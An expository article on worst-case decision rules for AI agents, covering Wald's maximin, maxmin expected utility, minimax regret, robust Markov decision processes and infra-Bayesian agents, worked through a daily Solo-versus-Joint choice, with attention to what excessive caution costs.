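# Worst-case fallback policies for AI agents, and when their caution costs too much

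## The maximin rule and the example used throughout

A worst-case fallback policy is a policy that an AI agent follows when it cannot show that anything better is safe. The agent may be a robot, a trading program or a language model that works through a task by itself. It acts on incomplete knowledge, and an action that looks best on average can turn out very badly. Since the 1940s, statisticians, economists and computer scientists have proposed rules that protect a decision-maker against the bad cases, and several designs for AI agents build on those rules. However, an agent that always prepares for the worst misses gains it could have had, and in some settings the fallback itself does harm.

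### Policies, environments and a daily choice

An agent's environment is everything outside it that determines what follows from its actions. The agent's policy is a rule for what it does in each situation. The standard mathematical model of an agent and its environment is the Markov decision process. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines it as a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each move from one state to the next under a given action, the transition probabilities (the chance of each next state once the agent has acted) and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action. In general, a policy can use the whole history and can randomise, but the simplest kind assigns one fixed action to each state.

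A policy π and transition probabilities P together produce a random stream of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on. The expected value of the policy is its average total reward over all the ways things could go, each weighted by its probability. Grand-Clément uses the discounted form:

R(π, P) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

The discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. An agent that knows P has the well-defined task of finding the policy that makes R largest, but difficulties arise when it does not know P.

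Each day, an agent chooses between working alone (Solo), for a guaranteed reward of 4, and attempting a shared project (Joint), for a reward of 10 if a partner turns up and 0 if not. We assume for now that the partner turns up with the same probability p every day, whatever the agent does. This can be modeled as a Markov decision process with only two states, which record whether the partner came the day before. The best choice is the same in both. Joint has an expected reward of 10p a day, so it is better than Solo when p is above 0.4. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, Solo forever is worth 40 and Joint forever is worth 100p, so the threshold is still 0.4.

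An agent that always plays Solo has a floor of 4. The floor is the lowest expected value that a design guarantees if its assumptions hold (here, that Solo yields 4). Solo is also the agent's fallback, the action it takes when it cannot show that another is safe. Suppose the partner actually comes nine days in ten. Joint is then worth 9 a day, so the agent loses 5 a day by playing Solo. This loss is the cost of caution, the value an agent gives up compared with the best policy for its actual environment.

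### When there is no probability to use

If the agent knows p, it only has to compare 10p with 4. The economist Frank Knight argued in 1921 that many decisions must be made without a known probability. He kept the word "risk" for uncertainty that numerical probabilities can represent. He thought such numbers do not apply when the decision-maker has no record of frequencies and no way to calculate the chances, or when the event is in some sense unique. Uncertainty to which a decision-maker assigns no single probability is now called Knightian uncertainty.

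*Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) describes a choice that is evidence that people do not always behave as if they had probabilities in mind, even probabilities they cannot name. There are two urns of 100 balls, red and black. One holds exactly 50 of each colour, and you do not know the mix in the other. You win $100 if you draw the colour you bet on. Most people do not care which colour they bet on within either urn, but they would rather bet on red from the known urn than on red from the unknown one, and they feel the same about black. No probabilities fit these preferences, because if red is more likely from the known urn, black must be less likely from it. Ellsberg put the question to many people in what he admits were nonexperimental conditions, but he cites an almost identical experiment by John Chipman with similar results. Perhaps more telling, a number of careful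 people kept to such choices after he had shown them the conflict, including the statistician Leonard Savage, whose own axioms the choices violate.

### Wald's rule

The statistician Abraham Wald supplied the best-known rule for choosing without probabilities. Sniedovich, in *Wald's Mighty Maximin*, sums it up as "In the face of uncertainty, assume the worst!" Let v(x, s) be the payoff of option x if the world is in state s, where the decision-maker knows only that s belongs to some set S. Maximin then means choosing the option whose worst possible result is best:

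max over x of [ min over s in S of v(x, s) ]

Suppose the agent knows nothing about its partner when it makes the daily choice. The states are the possible values of p, from 0 to 1. Solo's worst expected payoff is 4 and Joint's is 0, so a maximin agent plays Solo.

In Sniedovich's example, a public facility can choose one of five levels of protection against natural disasters, costing from nothing to $12 million, and there are five scenarios of increasing severity. The worst-case total of cost and damage ranges from $16 million with no protection to $12 million with full protection, so the cautious choice is full protection. It is the cheapest choice only in the most severe scenario. In the next most severe, it costs $6 million more than the best alternative, and in the mildest, where no damage occurs, the whole $12 million is wasted. Sniedovich likens the excess to an insurance premium.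 Philosophers and statisticians have long disputed whether the premium is worth paying, and the formula does not settle the question.

### Worst cases over probabilities

Wald's rule in its bare form cannot explain the urns, since every bet there has the same worst outcome, winning nothing. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, moved the worst case up a level, from outcomes to probability distributions. Their decision-maker has a set C of distributions and values each option f by its smallest expected utility over the set:

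V(f) = min over P in C of E_P[u(f)]

where u is the utility of an outcome. The option with the largest V wins. The quantity V(f) is the lower expectation of f, and the rule as a whole is maxmin expected utility.

Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the formula from conditions on preferences, most of them standard but two distinctive. The first is that mixing each of two options with the same sure payoff, in the same proportion, never reverses the preference between them. The second is that someone who is indifferent between two options likes a mixture of them at least as much as either, because the mixture is a hedge. A decision-maker's choices satisfy all the conditions exactly when the formula reproduces those choices for some utility function and some set C.

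The formula accounts for the usual preference between the two urns. A bet on the known urn is worth 50 (counting dollars as utility). A bet on the unknown urn is worth less, whichever colour one picks, because C contains some mixes that are bad for red and others that are bad for black. The formula also handles a harder case of Ellsberg's, an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. People commonly prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, yet prefer "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". If C contains every possible proportion, the lower expectations match both preferences, with about 33 for red and 0 for black, and about 67 for "black or yellow" and 33 for "red or yellow".

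An agent that looked only at worst outcomes, rather than worst distributions, would refuse Joint even if it knew that p was 0.999, because a no-show would still be possible. Rostek (2010), in *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory*, reports the usual complaint that people who chose this way would never invest or drive a car. Under maxmin expected utility, the agent averages over the probabilities it knows and takes the worst case only over those it doesn't. If it knows that p is 0.9, the set C has one member and the agent plays Joint. If it knows only that p lies between 0.5 and 0.95, Joint's lowest expected payoff is 5, and the agent still plays Joint. If the bottom of the range is 0.3 instead, that payoff falls to 3 and the agent plays Solo. The upper end of the range doesn't affect the choice.

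A maximin agent may not benefit from evidence, even when the evidence is free. Suppose the agent can see each day whether the partner came, including on days it plays Solo, and could follow the rule of playing Joint today if the partner came yesterday. The expected payoff is 4(1 − p) + 10p², which is 8.5 a day at p = 0.9. But at p = 0.2 it is 3.6, less than the 4 that Solo guarantees, so the maximin agent rejects the rule. It rejects every other rule of this sort too, because any record that would lead it to play Joint could also arise, if only rarely, with a partner whose p is below 0.4, and playing Joint with that partner yields less than 4 on average.

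Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2023), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, prove a result of this kind for a large class of policy decisions. A policy maker chooses between a new policy and the status quo, using normally distributed data that might not reveal the better option, however much is collected. Maximin then preserves the status quo whatever the data. An agent can avoid this by using the data to shrink the set of models before taking the worst case, for instance by ruling out every p below 0.5 after a long run of good days. The floor is then guaranteed only if every model ruled out is false.

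### Minimax regret

Savage proposed a different use of the worst case in 1951. The regret of an option in a given environment is its shortfall from what the best option for that environment would have earned:

r(x, s) = [ max over y of v(y, s) ] − v(x, s)

The minimax-regret rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. (The cost of caution is also a regret, that of the cautious policy in the agent's actual environment.) If the agent knows nothing about the partner, Solo's largest regret is 6, at p = 1, where Joint would have yielded 10. Joint's largest regret is 4, at p = 0. If the agent has to pick one or the other, minimax regret selects Joint, whereas maximin selects Solo.

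Randomising gives a lower maximum regret than either option alone. If the agent plays Joint with probability q, its regret is 4q when the partner never comes and 6(1 − q) when the partner always comes. Both equal 2.4 at q = 0.6, and the regret is smaller at every p in between. Manski (2009), in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, gives the general formula for a choice between a known option worth W and a new one worth anything from L to U, where W lies between L and U. The share for the new option that minimises maximum regret is (U − W)/(U − L), which here is (10 − 4)/(10 − 0) = 0.6.

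| Policy | Expected pay at p = 0 | at p = 0.4 | at p = 0.9 | at p = 1 | Floor | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Solo | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Always Joint | 0 | 4 | 9 | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Joint 60% of the time | 1.6 | 4 | 7 | 7.6 | 1.6 | 2.4 |

Mixing in this way reduces regret but lowers the floor. The agent's loss at p = 0.9 falls from 5 a day to 2, while the most it can guarantee drops to 1.6. That looks like a good trade for a system whose bad days are merely unprofitable, but it may not be for one whose worst days could be ruinous. Minimax regret does not distinguish between these cases.

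Mixing also generates information. Manski imagines a school district whose pupils complete an average of 2.7 grades of high school within four years. The district is considering a preparatory summer program, with which that average could be anywhere from 0 to 4. The formula initially assigns 32.5% of pupils to the program. In his made-up results the program does well, the bounds on its value tighten each year, and the share rises to 40%, 50%, 70% and finally 100%. A district using maximin would have enrolled nobody and so would have had no results. However, Montiel Olea and colleagues show a drawback of minimax regret: when the data leave enough uncertainty, infinitely many rules tie for the smallest worst-case regret, and these rules can lead to meaningfully different policies on the same data.

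### How four agent designs produce a floor

In a robust Markov decision process, the agent has a set of possible transition models and picks the policy with the highest worst-case value across them. That policy achieves at least this value under every model in the set. An infra-Bayesian agent has hypotheses that can contain Knightian uncertainty, and it picks the policy with the highest lower expectation. In safe policy improvement, the agent starts with data from an existing policy (the baseline policy) and departs from that policy only where there is enough data to limit the possible loss. A quantilizer samples at random from the better-rated part of a distribution of trusted actions (the base distribution), so its expected harm is at most a fixed multiple of the expected harm from sampling the whole distribution.

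Robust Markov decision processes and infra-Bayesian agents apply maximin literally. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) treat the two as closely related, differing mainly in how they represent uncertainty. Safe policy improvement and quantilizers instead limit how far an agent departs from trusted behaviour, so the minimum they guarantee depends on how good that behaviour is. If the baseline policy is a daily coin toss between Solo and Joint, an agent that matches it is guaranteed an average of 6.5 a day with a partner who comes nine days in ten, but only 2 with a partner who never comes.

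## Robust Markov decision processes: planning for the worst model in a set

Of the four designs, the robust Markov decision process stays closest to Wald's rule. The agent applies maximin to the discounted return R(π, P), taking the worst case over its uncertainty set U, the collection of transition models that it treats as possible:

max over π of [ min over P in U of R(π, P) ]

This number is the floor, and it holds if the true model is in the set, the agent has the rewards right, and the states record everything that affects what happens next. Grand-Clément traces the idea back to 1973 and presents it as a game. The agent commits to a policy, and then an imagined opponent, Nature, chooses the model that is worst for that policy. Nature chooses only once, knowing the policy but not the outcomes of any random choices the policy makes.

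### Robust value iteration

Comparing every policy under every model is hopeless in all but tiny problems. Robust value iteration works with the values of states instead:

1. Give every state s a provisional value v(s), for instance 0.
2. For each state and action, find the least favourable transition probabilities in the set, meaning those that minimise the expected reward of the next step plus γ times the provisional value of the next state.
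3. Replace v(s) with the best of these worst-case numbers over the actions available in s.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the values barely change. Then, in each state, choose the action that gave the best number.

Steps 2 and 3 together amount to one formula, in which s′ is the next state:

new v(s) = max over a of [ min over P(s, a) of Σ P(s, a, s′) (r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′)) ]

Suppose the agent in the daily choice knows only that its partner turns up with a probability p of at least 0.29. In the first round, Joint yields 2.9 in the worst case and Solo yields 4, so both states get the value 4. In the second round, Solo is worth 4 + 0.9 × 4 = 7.6 and Joint is worth 2.9 + 3.6 = 6.5. The values rise to 10.84 in the third round and approach 40, and Solo has the higher value in every round. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so after 44 rounds the values are within 0.4 of their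 limit. An agent that gives more weight to the distant future needs more rounds.

An ordinary planner runs the same loop without the inner minimum, so the robust planner's only extra computation is a search for that minimum in each state. This search is quick for the usual kinds of set.

### What rectangularity assumes

Step 2 looks for the worst probabilities in each state separately. The answer is correct only if a single model in the set can combine all those choices, a condition called rectangularity. In an (s,a)-rectangular set, the transition probabilities for one state-action pair place no restriction on those for any other pair. The weaker condition, s-rectangularity, requires independence only between states, so the probabilities for different actions in the same state can depend on one another.

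To see the difference, suppose instead that the partner always turns up at one of two sites, at A with an unknown probability p and otherwise at B. Joint at A yields 10p on average and Joint at B yields 10(1 − p). An s-rectangular set can represent this link between the two actions, so the agent can toss a coin each day to choose a site and earn 5 on average whatever p is, more than Solo yields. An (s,a)-rectangular set cannot represent the link, so it also contains models in which the partner is at neither site. The worst-case average for any mixture of the two sites then drops to 0, and the planner chooses Solo again.

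The coin toss is typical of s-rectangular problems, where the best robust policy may have to randomise. Problems with an (s,a)-rectangular set always have an optimal policy that assigns one fixed action to each state.

Without rectangularity, even finding the worst case for a single fixed policy is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Nobody knows a fast general method for such problems. Grand-Clément's proof, adapted from Joel Goh and colleagues, uses the problem of deciding whether a network of one-way roads between towns allows a round trip that visits every town exactly once.

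Let each town be a state, and let the agent earn 1 whenever it is in its home town. The agent makes no decisions. Nature sets the probability of taking each road, under the restriction that the probabilities of arriving at any town from all the others also add up to 1. This keeps the average time between visits home to at most n steps. The agent's return is at least 1/(1 − γⁿ), and it equals that value only if the agent comes home exactly every n steps. Nature can bring that about only if the round trip exists, so anyone who could compute the worst case could also solve the puzzle. The problem is hard because, under the restriction on arrivals, the probabilities chosen at one town limit those available at others, which cannot happen in a rectangular set.

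Rectangularity is also more than a convenient sufficient condition. Grand-Clément shows that the state-by-state calculation is right for all rewards, starting points and discount factors only if the set is s-rectangular once all weighted averages of its models have been added. (The result covers sets that are compact, meaning that they include their own boundaries.)

Those averages affect how a robust agent behaves. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, the agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. One always leads to a state with a reward of 1 and the other to a state with no reward, but the agent doesn't know which is which. If the set contains just these two possibilities, the best policy without memory is to toss a coin every time, which guarantees an expected discounted reward of 2.37 at γ = 0.9. An agent that tries one action at random, sees the result and then sticks with the good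 action guarantees 4.29.

The advantage disappears if the set also contains every model in between. In one of these, both actions succeed half the time, so the agent learns nothing from the first trial. Most sets used in practice contain every model within some distance of an estimate, so they include the in-between models. If such a set is also s-rectangular, some policy that ignores the past is optimal.

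### The price: every state turns bad at once

Suppose the agent knows that its partner comes with probability p on odd days and 1.2 − p on even days, where p is between 0.3 and 0.9. Joint yields an average of 6 a day whatever p is. With γ = 0.9 and a start on an odd day, Joint forever is worth at least 58, against 40 for Solo. A rectangular set lets the probabilities on odd and even days vary independently, so it includes a partner who comes with probability 0.3 on both. Joint then has a worst case of 3 a day, so the planner chooses Solo and loses an average of 2 a day because of a model that the agent already knows is false.

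Statistical error causes the same problem. An agent that estimates 20 transition probabilities from separate data will usually get some too high and others too low. A rectangular planner plans for the case where all 20 errors are unfavorable.

### Building the set from data

The usual recipe starts from observed frequencies and adds a margin of error that shrinks as the number of observations grows. For a single success probability, Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple margin. If the partner came on a fraction p̂ of n independent days, then with probability at least 1 − δ

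p ≥ p̂ − √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

Suppose the partner has come on all three days so far. At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05) the margin is 0.71, so the lower bound on p is about 0.29. Joint then has a guaranteed value of 2.9, so the planner picks Solo.

At an observed rate of 0.9, the margin must fall below 0.5 before Joint's guarantee exceeds 4. That takes just under six trials. The exact record matters with so few observations:

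| Days the partner came | Lower bound on p | Guaranteed pay from Joint | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 0.29 | 2.9 | Solo |
| 5 of 5 | 0.45 | 4.5 | Joint |
| 5 of 6 | 0.33 | 3.3 | Solo |
| 9 of 10 | 0.51 | 5.1 | Joint |

Hoeffding's bound is looser than the exact binomial bound, which is 0.37 after three successes and 0.47 after four. A planner that used the exact bound would switch to Joint one day earlier. Some of the loss from caution can therefore come from the choice of statistical formula rather than from the agent's attitude to risk.

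The delay is much longer when the better action is only slightly better. At an observed rate of 0.5, Joint yields 1 a day more than Solo, but the planner needs about 150 trials before it switches. If the true rates match the observed ones, the agent loses roughly 150 while it waits, compared with 30 when the rate is 0.9. Both figures assume the agent can still watch the partner on days when it plays Solo.

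In larger problems, the agent needs a set for every state and action. One common choice is all next-state distributions within a distance ε of the observed frequencies, with a smaller ε where there are more observations. Grand-Clément gives the resulting guarantee that if the set contains the true model with a given probability, such as 95%, the policy earns at least its computed worst case in the true environment with at least that probability.

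That works only if the set contains the true model, so all of its bounds must hold at once. For an agent with 1,000 choices like the one between Solo and Joint, a standard way to keep the overall chance of error at 5% is to allow each bound only a 0.005% chance of error. At an observed rate of 0.9, each choice then needs 20 trials instead of six.

### Less pessimistic sets

Several proposals try to keep the floor while ruling out the most far-fetched models. Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, link the states through shared causes. A patient's chances of getting better or worse, for instance, depend on the same genes and the same disease whatever state the patient is in. Their model writes each transition distribution as a weighted average of a few underlying distributions, or factors:

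P(s, a) = u₁(s, a) w₁ + … + uᵣ(s, a) wᵣ

The weights u are known and the factors w are uncertain. If each factor can vary independently of the others, the set is r-rectangular, and the planner can still use a form of robust value iteration.

Goyal and Grand-Clement compared this kind of set with an s-rectangular one in two simulated problems. In the first, an operator decides when to repair a deteriorating machine. In the second, a doctor chooses among three drug doses for a patient who may die. Scores are scaled so that the non-robust optimal policy gets 100 under the estimated model. In the results below, the uncertainty sets allow errors of up to 0.09 in an individual probability, the largest of the three limits tested. The last column shows the average score over 10,000 randomly drawn models with errors up to the same limit.

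| Problem and set | Score under the estimated model | Worst case in the planner's own set | Average over random models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine, r-rectangular | 100.0 | 90.0 | 97.6 |
| Machine, s-rectangular | 97.8 | 86.6 | 95.8 |
| Drug dose, r-rectangular | 92.9 | 36.6 | 73.8 |
| Drug dose, s-rectangular | 89.6 | 38.7 | 64.9 |

The r-rectangular planner did better on average in both problems, and Goyal and Grand-Clement conclude that its set is the less conservative model of uncertainty. But in the machine problem, its policy was the same as the ordinary optimal policy at every error limit.

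In the drug problem, the ordinary policy's worst case in the s-rectangular set was 31.5. The robust planner for that set raised it to 38.7 but gave up 10.4 points under the estimated model. The r-rectangular planner gave up 7.1 points and raised the worst case in its set only from 35.6 to 36.6. Anyone who cares mainly about the worst case might well prefer the s-rectangular planner.

The comparison itself is also a problem, because the two sets differed in size as well as structure. The s-rectangular set limited the total error for each state, and all of that error could fall on the one action that the policy used. That action's probabilities could therefore contain up to 1.4 times as much total error as the r-rectangular set allowed in the machine problem, and up to 1.7 times as much in the drug problem. For a policy that always takes the same action in a given state, such as the ordinary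 optimal policy, the s-rectangular worst case was almost certain to be lower.

Grand-Clément's 2026 introduction shows that if rewards depend only on the current state and action, as they did in both experiments, every fixed policy has the same worst case under an r-rectangular set as under a larger, (s,a)-rectangular set. The larger set results from letting every state and action have its own version of the factors.

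Nature always does best by steering the agent towards low-value states, and these are the same states wherever the agent starts. The worst version of each factor is therefore the same everywhere, so forcing the states to share it doesn't restrict Nature. So the milder results of 2018 must come from the tighter error limits, not from the links between states. The links can matter when the reward depends on the next state, as it does with Joint, but then evaluating a single policy is NP-hard even with one factor.

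Another approach, the "lightning does not strike twice" model, lets the transition probabilities differ from the estimate on at most k occasions. Suppose the partner's probability of coming is 0.9 but may drop to 0.29 on any three days. Each bad day lowers a Joint player's expected reward by 6.1. Even if the bad days come first, when discounting reduces the losses least, choosing Joint forever is still worth about 73, far more than Solo's 40.

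The planner can solve such problems by keeping k + 1 copies of every state, one for each number of deviations so far. The best policy may then depend on that number, and Grand-Clément asks how an agent could know it. A single no-show can happen on a good day or a bad one, so the agent can't be sure from it which kind of day it was. Joint forever avoids this problem because it doesn't use the count.

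A Bayesian planner replaces the hard set with a probability distribution over models and protects itself against, say, the worst 5%. If it starts by treating all values of p as equally likely, then after three successes in three trials it is 95% sure that p is above 0.47. Joint is worth at least 4.7 at that level, so this planner plays Joint on the same data that led the Hoeffding planner to play Solo. The Bayesian guarantee holds on average over the values of p that the agent considered likely beforehand, whereas Hoeffding's holds for every possible p. If partners are in fact mostly unreliable, the Bayesian guarantee fails more than 5% of the time.

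Soft variants let Nature choose any model but add a penalty to the score of models far from the estimate, which discourages Nature from choosing them. With a penalty of 10(p̂ − p)² and an observed rate of 1, the worst case for Joint is at p = 0.5, where its score is 7.5. This guarantees only that Joint's expected reward is at least 7.5 − 10(1 − p)², so the reward can fall below 7.5, and the guarantee weakens as the true p gets further from the estimate. A planner can also take the worst case of its gain over a baseline policy, as in safe policy improvement.

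### When the worst case cannot decide

Maximin ranks policies only by their worst case, and different policies can have the same worst case. Suppose the agent knows that p is at least 0.4. Solo and Joint then both have a worst case of 4, as does every mixture of the two. Maximin ranks them all equally, even though Joint does better than the others at every p above 0.4.

*Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) proposes breaking such ties by choosing a maximin-optimal policy that is also best-effort, meaning that no other policy strictly dominates it. One policy strictly dominates another if it does at least as well under every model in the set and better under at least one. The paper proves that every s-rectangular problem has a policy that is both maximin-optimal and best-effort. In the example with p at least 0.4, the rule selects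 Joint.

Their own illustration has two states. The agent earns nothing in state 1 and 1 per step in state 2. From state 2 it falls back to state 1 half the time. From state 1, action a₁ takes it to state 2 with probability ξ and action a₂ does so with probability 2ξ, where ξ can be anything from 0 to 0.5. If β is the probability that the agent chooses a₁, its chance of moving up at each step is q = (2 − β)ξ. Solving the value equations with γ = 0.9 gives the value of starting in state 1:

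V = 0.9q / (0.055 + 0.09q)

At ξ = 0 the agent never leaves state 1, so every policy has a worst case of zero and every policy is maximin-optimal. At any other ξ, V rises with q, and q is largest when the agent always plays a₂. At ξ = 0.1, always playing a₂ is worth 2.5 and always playing a₁ is worth 1.4. At ξ = 0.5 the values are 6.2 and 4.5. So a₂ strictly dominates everything else and is the only best-effort choice. (A figure caption in the paper names a₁ as the winner, but the formula and the main text both favour a₂.)

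To find a best-effort policy in general, Abate and colleagues first run robust value iteration and keep all the policies that tie for the best worst case. If only one policy remains, no other can dominate it, so the search ends. Otherwise they run value iteration again to find which of the tied policies do best under the most favourable model in the set. If some still tie, they compare how fast each policy's value rises as the model moves away from the worst case, and then how fast it falls as the model moves away from the best case.

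One test of the method uses a grid where a robot sometimes slips and stays in place. The robot has two versions of each move. One slips with a fixed probability, and the other's slip probability is no higher and may be lower. Both have the same worst case, so a robust planner has no reason to prefer the other version, even though it is never worse and may be better. PRISM, a widely used program for analysing Markov decision processes, mostly kept whichever version was listed first in its input. It chose the better version in 85–90% of states when that version was listed first, but in only 21–23% when it was listed second.

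With the second round of value iteration, the share was 100% in every test. The extra round increased the running time from about two seconds to four with 100 states, and from about 50 seconds to between 54 and 61 with 10,000 states. The team tried the comparison of slopes in its own software on smaller grids, where it was enough by itself and added less than 10% to the running time.

These grids were designed to produce ties, and the method has no effect without them. If the lower bound on p is 0.39 instead of 0.4, Joint's worst case is 3.9 and Solo is the only maximin choice. The planner then picks Solo, although Joint could yield 6 a day more and could never yield more than 0.1 a day less. Abate and colleagues suggest extending the method to policies that are close to the best worst case, which would cover this example if the agent accepted a worst case 0.1 lower.

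Exact ties arise naturally when the uncertainty set is so wide that it contains a model in which the agent's actions make no difference, such as ξ = 0 in the two-state example. An agent with very little data can easily end up with such a set. Plain maximin then gives it no guidance, but the best-effort rule still excludes every policy that another policy strictly dominates.

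## Infra-Bayesian agents: a worst case inside each hypothesis

A robust planner has a single uncertainty set, and its designer must decide how wide to make it. The planner may play Solo forever if the set is wide, and its floor may be false if the set is narrow. An infra-Bayesian agent gives prior weights to many such sets, some wide and some narrow, and learns from experience which it can rely on. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing this framework, infra-Bayesianism, in 2020. They wanted agents that do acceptably well in a world they cannot fully describe.

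### Why the true environment is missing from the hypotheses

Most guarantees for learning agents assume realizability, meaning that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy argues that this assumption cannot hold for an agent that is part of the world it is learning about. Such an agent would need a perfect model of itself, and if anyone showed it the model's prediction of its next action, it could do the opposite. The agent also has to calculate with all of its hypotheses, so each must be simpler than the agent, but the world that contains the agent is more complex than the agent.

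A wrong hypothesis can still be good enough. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) describes an agent that watches coin flips and assumes the coin has a fixed but unknown bias, with every bias equally likely. After h heads in n flips, the agent expects heads next with probability (h + 1)/(n + 2). If the flips alternate between heads and tails, this estimate settles at 1/2, so the agent misses the pattern, but this does little harm.

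Now suppose the series is one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. At the end of each long run, the agent assigns a probability of about 2/3 to the side that has just come up. It then sees only the other side, for longer than the whole series so far.

A false assumption can also make an agent earn less than it could have guaranteed. Suppose the agent in the daily choice estimates p with the same formula, sees each day whether the partner came, and plays Joint whenever its estimate is above 0.4. The partner has worked out this rule and comes only on days when the agent plays Solo. The estimate rises after each Solo day and falls after each Joint day, so it stays around 0.4. The agent plays Solo on 40% of days and earns nothing on the rest, so it averages 1.6 a day, whereas playing Solo every day would have earned it 4 a day.

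Good performance under every hypothesis does not rule out such failures. Matolcsi (2023), in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, constructs policies that do well in every environment the agent considers and fail in a simple one that it does not. In the daily choice, such an agent could learn sensibly except that, if the partner has so far come strictly every other day, it plays Joint when he is due to stay away and Solo when he is due to come. With any fixed p strictly between 0 and 1, strict alternation soon ends, so the flaw barely lowers the agent's payoff. With a partner who really does alternate, the agent earns 2 a day. Matolcsi admits that the construction is contrived, but the usual guarantee does not exclude it.

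Realizability is sufficient for learning, but some agents can learn without an exact model. A reader commenting on Gelb's post gives the example of an unknown function that assigns a number to any network. The number is either the size of the largest group of points that are all connected to each other or the size of the largest group in which no two are connected. Both are very hard to compute, but a single query about a fully connected network reveals which function it is. According to a reply in the same thread, such cases are rare outside contrived examples.

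### Laws that constrain an adversary

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis describes only part of the environment. We can picture it as a law that constrains an imagined adversary called Murphy, who knows the agent's policy and wants to minimize its reward. Murphy can do anything the law permits. He resembles Nature in a robust Markov decision process, except that he can change his behaviour from day to day in response to what has happened.

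Kosoy's standard example is an endless sequence of bits. A law might require every even-numbered bit to be zero and leave the odd-numbered ones open. The agent can use this law even if no computer could predict the odd-numbered bits. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis would have to assign probabilities to those bits too.

Formally, a law corresponds to a credal set, a closed and convex set of probability distributions. "Convex" means that the set contains every weighted average of its members. Adding the averages does no harm, because an average of two expected values is never below the lower of the two. (These are distributions over whole histories, so an average amounts to Murphy tossing a coin once at the start. He does not toss it again each day, as he could in the earlier example where adding the in-between models made learning useless.)

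The agent values a policy under a law by its lower expectation, as in Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule. The value of the law is the highest lower expectation that any policy achieves. For example, the law "the partner comes at least 80% of the time" means that Murphy must set the chance to 0.8 or more every day. Its value is 8 a day, which Joint achieves. The law "anything may happen" has a value of 4 a day, which Solo achieves.

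### Weighted and unweighted mixtures

An agent with several laws can combine them in two ways. In a weighted mixture, each law i has a prior weight wᵢ and a credal set Cᵢ, and the value of a policy π is

V(π) = Σ wᵢ × [ min over P in Cᵢ of E_P(reward of π) ]

Suppose the first law above has weight w and "anything may happen" has weight 1 − w. For a single day, Joint is worth 8w + 0 × (1 − w) = 8w, so it beats Solo when w is above 0.5.

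A Knightian mixture has no weights. The agent pools the two credal sets and takes the worst case over the whole pool. Joint is then worth 0, so the agent plays Solo however strong the case for the 80% law is. Designers can nest the two kinds of mixture, using weights only where they trust their probabilities.

Weights make the agent more willing to take risks, but they also weaken its worst-case guarantee. At w = 0.6, the agent plays Joint because its value, averaged over the prior, is 4.8. If the partner never comes, the agent gets nothing. The 4.8 is guaranteed only to the extent that the prior is right.

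For a single day, the weighted agent is the same as a robust planner whose set contains every p from 0.8w upwards. Over many days they differ, because a rectangular planner lets Murphy choose p afresh each day. At w = 0.3, that planner expects 2.4 from Joint every day and never tries it. The infra-Bayesian agent takes into account that a law which holds on the first day still holds on every later day.

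Suppose there are 100 days and no discounting. The agent could play Joint until it is at least 20 behind what Solo would have earned, then play Solo for the remaining days. Each no-show loses 4 relative to Solo and each success gains 6, so Murphy can leave it at most 22 behind. Under "anything may happen", it therefore earns at least 378, compared with 400 from Solo. Under the 80% law, it gives up on Joint in fewer than one in 2,000 runs, so it earns almost 800 on average. This policy beats Solo whenever w is above about 0.05.

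Plain maximin rejects any such trial of Joint, but an agent that gives a small weight to one informative law will accept one if it has time to test that law.

### Updating without abandoning the plan

Ordinary Bayesian agents update by discarding the possibilities that their observations rule out and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. An agent that does this separately to each distribution in a credal set can abandon its own best plan.

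Consider again Ellsberg's urn, with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball, and you win $100 if it is yellow. If it isn't, you learn only that, and then bet on red or black, again for $100. Since yellow wins either way, planning to bet on black amounts to betting on "black or yellow", and planning to bet on red amounts to betting on "red or yellow". The lower expectations are the same as before, about $67 and $33, so a maximin agent plans to bet on black.

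Then you hear that the ball is not yellow. If you update each distribution separately, the chance of red is at least 1/3, but the chance of black could be 0. A maximin agent now bets on red, even though its original plan already allowed for this news. Kosoy explains in the AXRP interview that the original plan hedges between branches of the future, and an agent that forgets the other branches no longer has a reason to hedge.

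Her solution with Appel is to attach a running total to each distribution. The basic object, called an a-measure, is a pair (λμ, b), where μ is a probability distribution over histories, λ is a scale factor and b is a constant. It gives a payoff function f the value λE_μ[f] + b. Aryal and colleagues set out the update as follows:

1. Keep the part of λμ that fits the observation, without rescaling it.
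2. Work out what the agent would have earned on average in the branches that the observation rules out, and add that amount to b.
3. Shift and rescale the whole set so that a sure payoff of 0 is again worth 0 and a sure payoff of 1 is worth 1.

In symbols, where L is 1 for histories that fit the observation and 0 for the others, and g is the total return, the first two steps are

(λμ, b) → (λμL, b + λμ((1 − L)g))

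Suppose the urn holds B black balls. After the news that the ball is not yellow, red keeps its weight of 1/3, black keeps B/90, and b becomes the expected winnings from yellow, 100 × (60 − B)/90. A bet on red is worth about 33 plus b, which is lowest at B = 60, where b is zero. A bet on black is worth 100B/90 + 100(60 − B)/90, or about 67 for every B. Step 3 changes nothing here. The agent therefore bets on black, as it planned. Murphy can only remove black balls by replacing them with yellow ones, which would have won anyway.

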